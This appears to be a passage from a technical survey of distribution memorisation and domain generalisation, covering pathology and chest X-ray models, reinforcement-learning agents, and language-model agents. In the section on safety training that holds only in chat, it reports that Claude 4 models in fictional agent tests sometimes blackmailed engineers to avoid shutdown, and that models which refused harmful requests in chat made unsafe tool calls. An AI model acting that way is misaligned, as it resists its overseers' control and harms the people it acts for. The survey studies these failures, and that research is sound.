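Recent pathology models still use the medical centre as a shortcut, though some do so much less than others. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the features of six foundation models, using slides from two centres in each of four cancer datasets. They varied the link between centre and diagnosis in the training data from none to complete, keeping the number of slides fixed. The test data had no such link.

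Accuracy generally fell as the link between diagnosis and centre got stronger, usually substantially. Averaged over all strengths of the link and all four datasets, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) was 85.0% with the best foundation model and 67.3% with the worst, using the same type of classifier. Part of this difference comes from how good the features are in general, rather than how well they resist the shortcut. When the link is complete, all slides with one diagnosis come from one centre, so a model can't tell from the training data whether to learn the diagnosis or the centre.

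Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard correction that removes differences between centres in the average and spread of each feature. It lowered the combined score in 34 of 48 cases and raised it in 14. One likely reason for the lower scores is that when diagnosis and centre are linked, removing differences between centres can also remove signs of the disease.

Some foundation models seem to be fairly consistently more robust than others. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compared 20 models on three benchmarks, and their robustness rankings largely agreed, with a correlation of about 0.90. Fine-tuning can also make a model's features depend less on the centre. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), it did so for every model, with comparatively little change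 in how well the features separated the classes.

### What happens at a new hospital

The pathology results above either concern centres that also appear in the training data or describe how the features behave on a benchmark. Results on held-out centres are more mixed. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* evaluated ten models on two tasks. Accuracy at detecting whether a slide contained a tumour stayed high at new centres and with new scanners, but accuracy at classifying tissue types in small patches clearly fell. Ordinary cross-validation had not revealed this drop because it mixes the centres.

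A model can also fail at a new hospital without having learned a hospital shortcut. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested two chest X-ray models from NIH on images from other hospitals. On eight findings shared with CheXpert, one model's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. On ten findings shared with VinDr-CXR, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because the labels there were cleaner.

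However, the cut-offs chosen at NIH for calling a finding present often failed elsewhere. At CheXpert, the first model detected only 0.8% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42.4% at NIH. It still ranked patients well, with an AUC above 0.82 for oedema, but nearly all of their scores were below the cut-off, which the AUC alone would not show.

A shortcut can also work at every hospital. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the similar example of pacemakers as a sign of chronic heart disease. Because these shortcuts carry over to new hospitals, they are not distribution memorisation, and comparing hospitals won't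 reveal them.

### Why invariance may not be enough

Removing everything that varies between hospitals would remove the shortcut, but it could also remove useful information. Diaz, Golland and colleagues studied this problem in segmentation, where a model outlines organs or tumours in a scan (*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, 2026). They first used a pretrained network to extract features that change little between scanners and types of scan. Models trained on these features alone did not consistently beat models trained on the original images.

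Their theory explains this as a limit on what stable features can do. Write S for the stable features, U for the unstable ones and H for the uncertainty about the label Y. If U carries any extra information about Y in environment e, then

Hₑ(Y | S, U) < H(Y | S).

The best predictor that uses both kinds of feature therefore beats the best one that uses only S. In the example with two hospitals, a patient from A is more likely to have the disease.

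A model given both the image and the stable features learns the shortcut again, because the image is more predictive in training and the model relies mainly on it. Diaz and colleagues therefore hide a random selection of the input channels at each training step, so the model sometimes has to predict from the stable features without the image. They prove, under some assumptions about training, that the trained model cannot ignore those features.

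Their method had the best average rank among ten methods on six datasets. The gains over ERM were largest when the type of scan changed. For blood vessels in the brain, the score for overlap with the correct outline rose from 24.6 to 47.8 out of 100. For prostate scans from new sites, the closest test of a new hospital, it rose only from 83.0 to 84.7. But with only five training patients, the prostate score rose from 27.8 to 64.2.

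The theory proves less than the title suggests. The inequality compares the best predictors for each environment separately, but the best way to use U at one hospital may be wrong at the next. A model that has learned hospital A's disease rate must still learn a new hospital's rate before that hospital's identity can help. The proof also guarantees only that the model uses the stable features. It may still use the unstable ones in a harmful way. The experiments show that combining stable and unstable features can work for segmentation, but they don't test whether the models recognise hospitals or use disease rates.

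## Do agents trained in many environments memorise them?

Agents often memorise their training environments when there are few of them, and even 100,000 environments don't prevent failure if they all share a misleading cue. The clearest evidence comes from video games. Agents built on language models also do much better in the environments they trained in than in others, but part of that gap exists because training can erase skills the model already had.

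In *reinforcement learning*, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and acts. An environment can be a game level, a website or a set of software tools. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. Its reward depends on the whole sequence of actions, and nobody labels the right action at each step.

### How many game levels are enough?

Researchers used to test game-playing agents on the levels they had trained on, so they could not tell a memorised route from skill. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game with a practically endless supply of computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the right. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels for the same number of steps, then tested them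 on new levels from the same generator.

| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The agent with an unlimited supply of levels played about two million of them, so the agent with only 100 levels must have played each one roughly 20,000 times. The second agent had almost nothing left to learn from its 100 levels, yet it failed on a third of new levels.

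The number of training levels an agent needs to do equally well on new ones depends on the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes. A small gap doesn't guarantee a good agent, though, because an agent can memorise little and still lack skill. A smaller network trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels solved 89.2% of them and 87.6% of new ones.

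*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Larger networks did better on new levels, whereas the larger transformers in the regression experiments usually needed more tasks before they stopped memorising.

They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, much as an older benchmark of Atari games does. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

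### Not knowing which environment this is

Even the best possible policy for the training levels can be a poor one for new levels from the same generator. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map is the better policy there. But if it misreads more than 5% of maps in new zoos, looking through the windows would work better in those.

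The map always shows where the otters are, but training on a finite set of zoos leaves the robot unsure how to read new maps. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as uncertainty about which environment the agent is in. Many possible environments are consistent with everything it saw in training, and at test time it doesn't know which of them it faces. If the agent's prior beliefs about the possible environments are right, the best policy for a new environment is the one with the highest average reward over those that remain possible. That policy may take actions that are not optimal in any single environment, such as looking through windows.

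A guessing game shows how much this can matter. The agent sees a picture and guesses its label until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. Suppose it has learned the training pictures perfectly, but for a new picture it gives one label a probability of 80% and another 20%. If it has up to 20 guesses, its options compare as follows:

| Policy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
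| Always guess the likelier label | 4 |
| Guess at random each time, with odds of 2 to 1 for the likelier label | 0.8 |
| Guess the likelier label, then the other | 0.2 |

Odds of 2 to 1 are best for an agent without memory, because the ideal guessing probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the agent's beliefs. All three policies are equally good on the training pictures, where the agent is certain. When Ghosh and colleagues ran this game with pictures of clothing, a standard algorithm learned the first policy and repeated its wrong guesses.

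Their method based on this idea trains four policies on overlapping random selections of levels and penalises disagreement between the policies. With 200 training levels, it beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. In the maze game with 50 training levels, the standard agent's score on new mazes fell during training and ended below the untrained agent's. The new method avoided this decline.

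An agent sometimes has to remember details of its current environment to act well. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider two environments that look identical at some point but require incompatible actions there. They prove that any agent close to optimal in both must carry different information in memory when it reaches that point. An agent goes wrong when it treats a new environment as one it already knows.

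### A cue that is the same in every level

More levels don't help if a misleading cue never varies. In CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end, so running to the right and seeking the coin earn the same reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin in random places (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

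*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, far more than agents need to close the ordinary gap between training and test performance. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50% for hitting it in passing. The coin's position is constant across the training levels but not the test levels, so comparing the training levels with each other cannot show that it is an unreliable cue.

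A little variation in the training levels can be enough to change what an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, and the agent became much better at seeking it, even though a policy that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2% of its reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it. Agents in mazes needed more variation. When the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, they kept using the corner as a cue until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

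Langosco and colleagues call this failure *goal misgeneralisation* and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Goal misgeneralisation fits the definition of distribution memorisation here, because the rule earns full reward in every training level and fails in new ones. But the agent hasn't memorised individual levels. It still runs and jumps well in new ones, but it runs to the wrong place.

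### The generalisation tax

A language model already knows a lot before reinforcement learning begins, so its failures in a new environment are harder to interpret. It may never have had the necessary skill, it may have lost the skill in training (*forgetting*), or it may have learned rules that work only in the training environments. Testing the model in the new environment before training helps to narrow this down, because a skill it never had can't explain a later drop in its score.

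In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B in one text-based environment at a time and tested it in three others. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online shop; ALFWorld, a set of household tasks; SciWorld, a set of similar tasks in a laboratory; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box across a grid. The table gives success rates, with the training environment in bold.

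| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell. (Another table in the paper gives 17.8% instead of 30.5% for the model trained in ALFWorld and tested in WebShop, which would make that fall larger.)

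Much of this looks like forgetting. The starting model in the table had been through a warm-up that trained it to imitate recorded attempts at ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. When Liu and colleagues skipped the warm-up, training in Sokoban cut the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0%, compared with a fall from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. The WebShop recordings were the model's own attempts, including failures, so they probably helped preserve an existing skill more than they taught a new one. Scores on Sokoban, which was not in the warm-up, instead held steady without the warm-up and fell by about a third with it.

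Another comparison looks more like memorisation. Liu and colleagues trained some models to act without writing out their reasoning. One such model, trained in ALFWorld without the warm-up, reached 77% there, slightly more than the 73% of a model that reasoned. In WebShop, where neither model had trained, it scored 0.8%, against 15.2% for the model that reasoned. However, the starting model may already have been worse at WebShop without reasoning, and the comparison doesn't include that score.

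To find which environments did the least damage, Liu and colleagues ranked them by how well the trained models did elsewhere. They then compared the ranking with two properties: the length of a typical state description, a proxy for how much the agent must read, and the average number of steps, a proxy for how much it must plan.

| Trained in | Rank for scores elsewhere | Characters per state | Steps per attempt |
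|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 1 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 2 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 4 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

The two best environments score high on both properties. Realism mattered less, since the abstract box puzzle was less harmful than the household tasks. But with only four environments, many other properties would also fit the ranking.

Liu and colleagues therefore tested one of the properties directly by adding irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, to the state descriptions. This raised the combined score in the other environments in all six comparisons, by 6% to 33% (calculated from the success rates they report). The added text mostly reduced losses relative to the starting model, and only one of the 15 individual scores ended above the starting model's.

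### Transfer between visual games

Training in one environment can also help in others. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built 179 visual environments and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on one game at a time. The table gives the model's scores, which can be negative.

| Trained on | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
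| FrozenLake | **97.7** | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| 2048 | 26.0 | **6.2** | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | **42.4** | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | **31.8** |

Eleven of the 12 scores on other games rose, whereas all 12 fell in the table from Liu and colleagues. Much of the difference is probably due to the starting scores. This model could hardly play any of the games, so it had little to forget, and training on any of them may have taught it basics such as how to give a valid move. The gains were still far smaller than those from training on the game itself. The only score that fell was on 2048, a game of merging numbered tiles, after training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake. Meng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned cautious local moves, which don't suit a game where every move rearranges the board.

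Meng and colleagues also trained the model on six categories of one-step puzzles and tested it on puzzle types held out from each category. Training on geometry lowered the scores for algorithmic tasks, graphs and combinatorial puzzles. The answer to many of the geometry tasks is a single quantity that the model can estimate from the picture, and they think this taught it to answer directly when it should have worked through the steps.

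Meng and colleagues conclude that training on varied skills transfers best. They base this on the total gains from training on each category, where cognition tasks come first with 33.1 points. But half of that total is improvement on cognition tasks themselves. Without each category's gain on its own tasks, algorithmic tasks lead with 27.8 points and cognition drops to 16.4, the second lowest. Geometry remains last with 10.5, so the evidence that narrow training transfers poorly is sounder than the evidence about which training transfers best.

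### Adding environments for language-model agents

Developers can enlarge a training set by adding tasks to one environment or by adding environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that adding tasks is not a substitute for adding environments.

*Agent-World* (2026) trained models on between 0 and 1,978 environments and tested them on four sets of tool-use tasks. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of environments increased, with large gains between 10 and 500 environments and smaller ones after that. Higher scores on new tasks could come from more varied practice as well as from less memorisation. To separate the two, we would also need to know how the gap between scores on training environments and new ones changed.

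*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. That comparison is weak, since the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 20,000 artificial problems spread over four environments with 25,000 real problems from programming contests. The artificial problems led to better results on mathematics tests, which neither training set covered. However, the two sets differed in their problems as well as in their number of environments.

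How far an agent's skill carries over depends on how different the new environment is. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching a fictional world, then tested them in other fictional worlds that shared no facts with it. Agents scored as well in new worlds of 1,000 entries as in the training world, and slightly worse in larger ones, so they had evidently learned to search, not just memorised facts. But the new worlds used the same kinds of question and the same search tool, which makes them more like new levels of a game than new games.

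*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) tested both kinds of change. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained in ALFWorld, succeeded at 66.7% of tasks in unseen ALFWorld environments but only 5.7% in WebShop. When it also learned to predict the results of its actions, these figures rose to 76.3% and 10.8%. The low WebShop scores don't prove memorisation, because a model this small may never have been able to do WebShop tasks. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a model five times the size scored close to zero in WebShop until it trained there.

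### Safety training that holds only in chat

Models can also learn good conduct in one context and fail to apply it in another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, which makes Claude, in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the environments used to train Claude 4 to avoid harm had been chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the blackmail was largely due to this gap in training, and that training had not actively encouraged it.

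That training never included tools, much as the coin was always in the same position. Kutasov and colleagues then added tool descriptions to the chats. They kept the requests the same, and the tools were no use for answering them, but misconduct in the agent tests fell substantially.

Training a model on close copies of the tests partly fitted it to the test scenarios, which is distribution memorisation applied to conduct. About 10,000 examples of a model resisting temptation in similar scenarios cut the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons cut it to 3%, and a larger set of those, with 85 million tokens (word fragments), cut it to about 1%. A model trained on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma did just as well on these tests as the one trained on the larger set, and behaved better in a broader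 assessment. The advice chats involved no tools, so safety training in chat can carry over to agents if it teaches the right things.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between chat and tool use in five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers wrote matched versions of each harmful request, some for chat and some for a model with tools, such as a wire transfer tool. They then counted how often a model that had refused in chat made an unsafe tool call.

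| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to unsafe tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Command R appears to be the safest, but it used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Its low figure is partly due to how rarely it used tools. The matched requests also differ in wording because the versions with tools name specific tools, so the tools may not account for the whole gap.

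Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. Each model has a direction in its internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat. In four of the five models, activity along this direction was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented only a minority of unsafe tool calls in most models, mainly by stopping the model from using tools. Failing to recognise harm in a new context therefore explains only part of the gap.

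Tools also weaken refusals in models that process images as well as text. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that access to tools raised the average rate of failed refusals from 22.1% to 26.3% in proprietary models and from 40.7% to 47.7% in open ones. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests in text. This also reduced harmful tool calls in three combinations of model and training recipe, but a recipe that worked for one model did not always work as well for another.

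Researchers disagree about whether earlier training on documents can make good conduct carry over. In 2026, Anthropic reported that after a model had trained on documents about how it should behave, fine-tuning on simple one-turn chats also improved its conduct as an agent with tools. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result. Documents describing AI systems that behave badly made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. Whether the documents described good or bad behaviour made little difference in realistic chat and agent tests. The two experiments used different documents, and Anthropic's included fine-tuning on good conduct afterwards, so the documents may work mainly by changing what a model learns from later examples.

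## How can memorisation be told apart from invariance?

We need data from outside the training environments to tell memorisation from invariance, and even then a good score shows only that the model works in the environments we tested. The good and bad predictors in Proposition 1 agree on every input from the training environments, so testing their outputs there can't distinguish them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly argue that every domain generalisation method assumes some kind of invariance, and that this assumption is untestable.

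Examining the features doesn't help either, because the extra bit that Wu and colleagues add to the representation is 0 in every training environment. Suppose we train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the features which training environment an input came from. The features have the same distribution in each training environment, so with two equally common environments even the best probe is right only 50% of the time. The model therefore appears to ignore the environment, even though it will treat the target differently.

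### Testing on environments left out of training

The most direct sign of distribution memorisation is a gap between a model's accuracy on fresh data from its training environments and its accuracy in environments left out of training. For the camera traps, this gap was 22 percentage points.

A gap can also arise because the target is harder, as in the earlier example where most of its labels were coin flips. To check this, we can train a reference model on labelled data from the target. If the reference model does no better there than the original, the original's errors don't show memorisation.

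The model may also have failed because it had too little data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares ERM on a version of Colored MNIST with a reference model that is given the digits in grey. With 500 training images, accuracy in the new environment was 69.0% for ERM and 82.0% for the reference model. With 2,000 images, it was 90.0% for ERM and 93.0% for the reference model. Distribution memorisation would have persisted with more data of the same kind, so it can't explain most of the 13-point gap at 500 images.

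A small gap is inconclusive too, because the held-out environments may share the misleading cue with the training environments. If none of the held-out cameras photographs snow, we can't tell from them how the classifier behaves in snow. Holding out an environment also means training without it, so if we retrain on everything before deployment, we have tested the training procedure but not the final model.

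Another sign of memorisation is that the gap shrinks as we add training environments, as it did when agents played more CoinRun levels. This sign can't reveal reliance on a cue that is the same in every environment, and it depends on which environments we add. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) starts with three Colored MNIST environments, in which colour predicts the label correctly 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. After the researchers added one where colour is correct 70% of the time, accuracy in the worst environment was still far below the median. Adding one where it is correct 20% of the time brought the two much closer.

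Much of this difference may come from colour's average accuracy in the pooled training data, as in the experiment by Zheng and Teng. When the 10% environment is the target, that average is 80% in the first case and 63% in the second. A shrinking gap therefore doesn't show that the learner has compared environments and found what they share.

### Probes, interventions and explicit memorisers

A probe for environment identity can detect a model that recognises its training environments and applies a separate rule in each. The probe misses the predictor in Proposition 1, and it can also give false positives, since even networks trained at a single hospital have features that distinguish hospitals.

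Information about the environment may also be hard to separate from useful content. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time. With features from Llama-3.1-8B, this revealed a gap of 8.4 percentage points. Removing the feature directions that identified the dataset lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by another 1.75 points, because those directions overlapped with the ones that distinguish malicious from harmless prompts.

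An intervention tests more directly whether a model uses a cue. We change the cue, such as the position of the coin in CoinRun, keep the rest of the input the same and see whether the prediction changes. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) shows how to choose which cues to change in photographs. The researchers trained classifiers to predict a person's gender label from one isolated feature, such as the background. Classifiers given colour, objects or background did better than chance in four benchmarks, while those given lighting stayed near chance in three of them. These results show which cues a model could use. To test whether the models under test did use them, the researchers altered such features and checked whether the outputs changed.

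Interventions test only the cues that someone thought to change. A clumsy edit can also mislead, because the model may react to traces of the editing.

When the tasks are simple enough, we can compare the model with an explicit memorising predictor, as in the transformer experiments. This works only on inputs where memorising and generalising give different answers, such as prompts from a new task.

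Nobody can write down the best memoriser for X-rays, but comparing a network with a crude one can still be informative. In the pneumonia study, ranking patients only by their hospital's disease rate gave a high pooled AUC, so a similar score from a neural network would not be evidence that it had learned to detect signs of pneumonia in the lungs. A network that clearly differs from the crude memoriser may still have memorised something else.

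### Four ways to fail in a new environment

A gap in accuracy doesn't show which part of the model is at fault. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, locate the fault by freezing the representation Φ and refitting the classifier on top of it. They compare four error rates:

- **A** is the model's error in the training environments.
- **B** is the error in the target after refitting the classifier on the target alone.
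- **C** is the error in the target after refitting the classifier on the training environments and the target together.
- **D** is the error in the target of the model as originally trained.

The differences between them measure four failure modes, which add up to D:

| Failure mode | Measure | What a large value means |
|---|---|---|
| Training set underfitting | A | The model has not learned the training environments |
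| Test set inseparability | B − A | No classifier on these features does well in the target |
| Training-test misalignment | C − B | The target needs a different classifier from the training environments |
| Classifier non-invariance | D − C | A classifier that suits both exists, but training did not find it |

We can apply this to three examples from earlier, with ε = 0.01 where it applies:

| Example | A | B | C | D |
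|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Four quadrants, using height | 1% | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| Coin-flip labels above 2 | 0.5% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

In Proposition 1, all of the error is classifier non-invariance, because a classifier that ignored the extra bit would be right in every environment. In the quadrant example, nearly all of the error is misalignment. Height predicts the label well in the target environment if the classifier's answers are reversed, but a classifier fitted to all three environments uses the relationship found in the two training environments. Distribution memorisation can therefore show up as different failure modes.

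The coin flips produce inseparability without any memorisation. Inseparability can mean either that the representation has discarded useful information or that the labels are unpredictable. Training an entire new model on the target can help tell these apart.

The refitting requires labelled data from the target, but Galstyan and colleagues also use probes that need only inputs. One probe predicts which training environment an input came from, and another does the same with the target included as an option. In Proposition 1 with two training environments, the first probe does no better than chance. The second can be right at least 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, because the extra bit identifies the target. This shows that the model's features differ in the target, but not that its predictions are wrong there.

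### Colored MNIST and Camelyon17

Galstyan and colleagues used a version of Colored MNIST with three digits and five environments. Each environment has its own colour for each digit, so colour identifies the digit within an environment but not in a new one. With ERM and most other methods, a probe on the features could not tell the training environments apart but could easily distinguish a new environment from them. The error in the new environment was usually above 80%, worse than guessing among three digits.

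Underfitting and inseparability were close to zero. The features still separated the digits in the new environment, but the classifier from training did not suit them. The models had become invariant only across the training environments.

The exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between the features and the environment. With the right penalty strength, it made the features invariant in the new environment too, and the error was 9% in both training and testing. With a weaker penalty, the total error stayed above 70% throughout training, which hid a change in its cause from underfitting to the other three failure modes.

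The pattern was different in Camelyon17, a dataset of about 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. The task is to detect tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply the training data, one the validation data and one the test data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives artefacts of slide staining and sample collection as examples of features that may work at the training hospitals but reduce accuracy at a new one.

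For the models that did well on Camelyon17, inseparability was the largest source of error at new hospitals. Even under ERM, the features became more alike across hospitals during training, and often became worse at separating tumour from normal tissue at the new hospitals. On Colored MNIST, error in the new environment tended to be higher when a probe could identify the environments more easily (a correlation of 0.4–0.5 for most methods), but there was no such correlation on Camelyon17.

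Galstyan and colleagues then froze a network pretrained on everyday photographs and trained only a classifier on top. ERM's error at the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%, although a probe could easily tell the hospitals apart using the frozen features. A model can therefore encode the environment and still work well in a new one. The experiment doesn't show that invariance caused the earlier errors, because the frozen network also had a different architecture and benefited from pretraining.

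### A diagnostic order

Someone with a trained model and data from several environments could run the tests in this order:

1. Compare accuracy on the training examples with accuracy on fresh examples from the same environments. A gap here is a sign of sample memorisation.
2. Retrain with each environment left out in turn, and look at each score separately, since an average can hide a failure.
3. Where accuracy drops, train a reference model on labelled data from that environment to see whether the environment is just harder.
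4. If the reference model does better, refit the original model's classifier on its frozen features to find out which part is at fault.
5. Change the suspected cues and check whether the predictions change.
6. Test the final model once, on an environment that played no part in the earlier steps.

### When model selection uses the test environment

The last step needs an untouched environment because choosing a model by its score in an environment leaks information about that environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured the effect by training each method with 20 random settings and choosing among the resulting models in three ways. The table gives accuracy on Colored MNIST, averaged over its three environments, each used in turn as the target.

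| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment, left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Held-out examples from the target | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a large advantage only when its settings are chosen using data from the target. Some settings produced a good predictor, but neither of the other two ways of choosing found them. Reporting only the last row would give the impression that IRM had found the invariant feature from the training environments alone.

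Choosing a model by its accuracy in the training environments avoids the leak but can favour the memorising model. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found cases in Camelyon17 and four of five other datasets where models that did better in the training environments did worse in new ones.

A separate validation environment is a reasonable compromise, but it may not resemble the target environment. In experiments by Galstyan and colleagues, the correlation between validation and test accuracy ranged from 0.31 to 0.98 on Colored MNIST, depending on the method, and there was almost no correlation on Camelyon17.

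### When pretraining already covers the new environment

Information about the target can also leak in through pretraining. Many benchmarks use networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of mostly photographs, and then count photographs as an "unseen" environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found that accuracy on such environments rose as the researchers froze more of the pretrained layers, which limited what the model could learn from the training environments. Training from scratch is the safest remedy, but most of the usual datasets are too small for it. The 2024 version therefore suggests starting from weights learned by self-supervised pretraining, which doesn't use labels, and testing on several environments.

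The problem is larger for models trained on data from the web. CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions, does well on drawings and paintings, which earlier networks trained on photographs handled poorly. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked how much of this success comes from having seen drawings and paintings in training. They distinguished *sample contamination*, where the training data contain copies of test images, from *domain contamination*, where they contain other images in the same style. An earlier study had removed near-copies of test images from CLIP's training data, and CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were drawings, paintings or other renditions.

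They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They used these classifiers to build one dataset of 57 million photographs and another of 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP from scratch on different mixtures of the two datasets, and removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
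|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy fell by more than half on renditions and rose slightly on photographs. On most rendition test sets, the model trained only on photographs was about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on the same number of random web images. This ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger datasets. The model did learn something about renditions from photographs, since its 17.8% accuracy on renditions is still far better than guessing among hundreds of classes.

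The test sets were contaminated as well. The model trained only on photographs scored 22.0% on renditions before the cleaning, about four points higher than after it, partly because some of the "renditions" were photographs.

Contamination makes a high score on drawings weak evidence that CLIP would do well on a style it has never seen, though it doesn't make CLIP less useful for classifying drawings. Retraining such a model without one style is usually too expensive, so *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) instead trains CLIP further to make it forget certain styles before testing it. This only approximates retraining, because the model may keep traces of those styles.

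### Do benchmarks penalise environmental features?

Even testing a model in a new environment may not reveal memorisation. In Colored MNIST, a model that relies on colour, the environmental feature, does badly in the target environment because colour usually predicts the wrong label there. If colour predicted the right label there 80% of the time, the same model would beat one that relies on shape.

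*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks have this flaw. The warning sign is *accuracy on the line*, a strong positive correlation, across many models, between accuracy in the training environments and accuracy in the new one. The paper derives conditions under which a benchmark reveals reliance on environmental features, and proves that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark reveals this reliance only if the misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new environment.

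Most of the datasets they checked showed accuracy on the line, including many from DomainBed and from WILDS, which includes Camelyon17. A later version of the paper suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change these correlations in real data.

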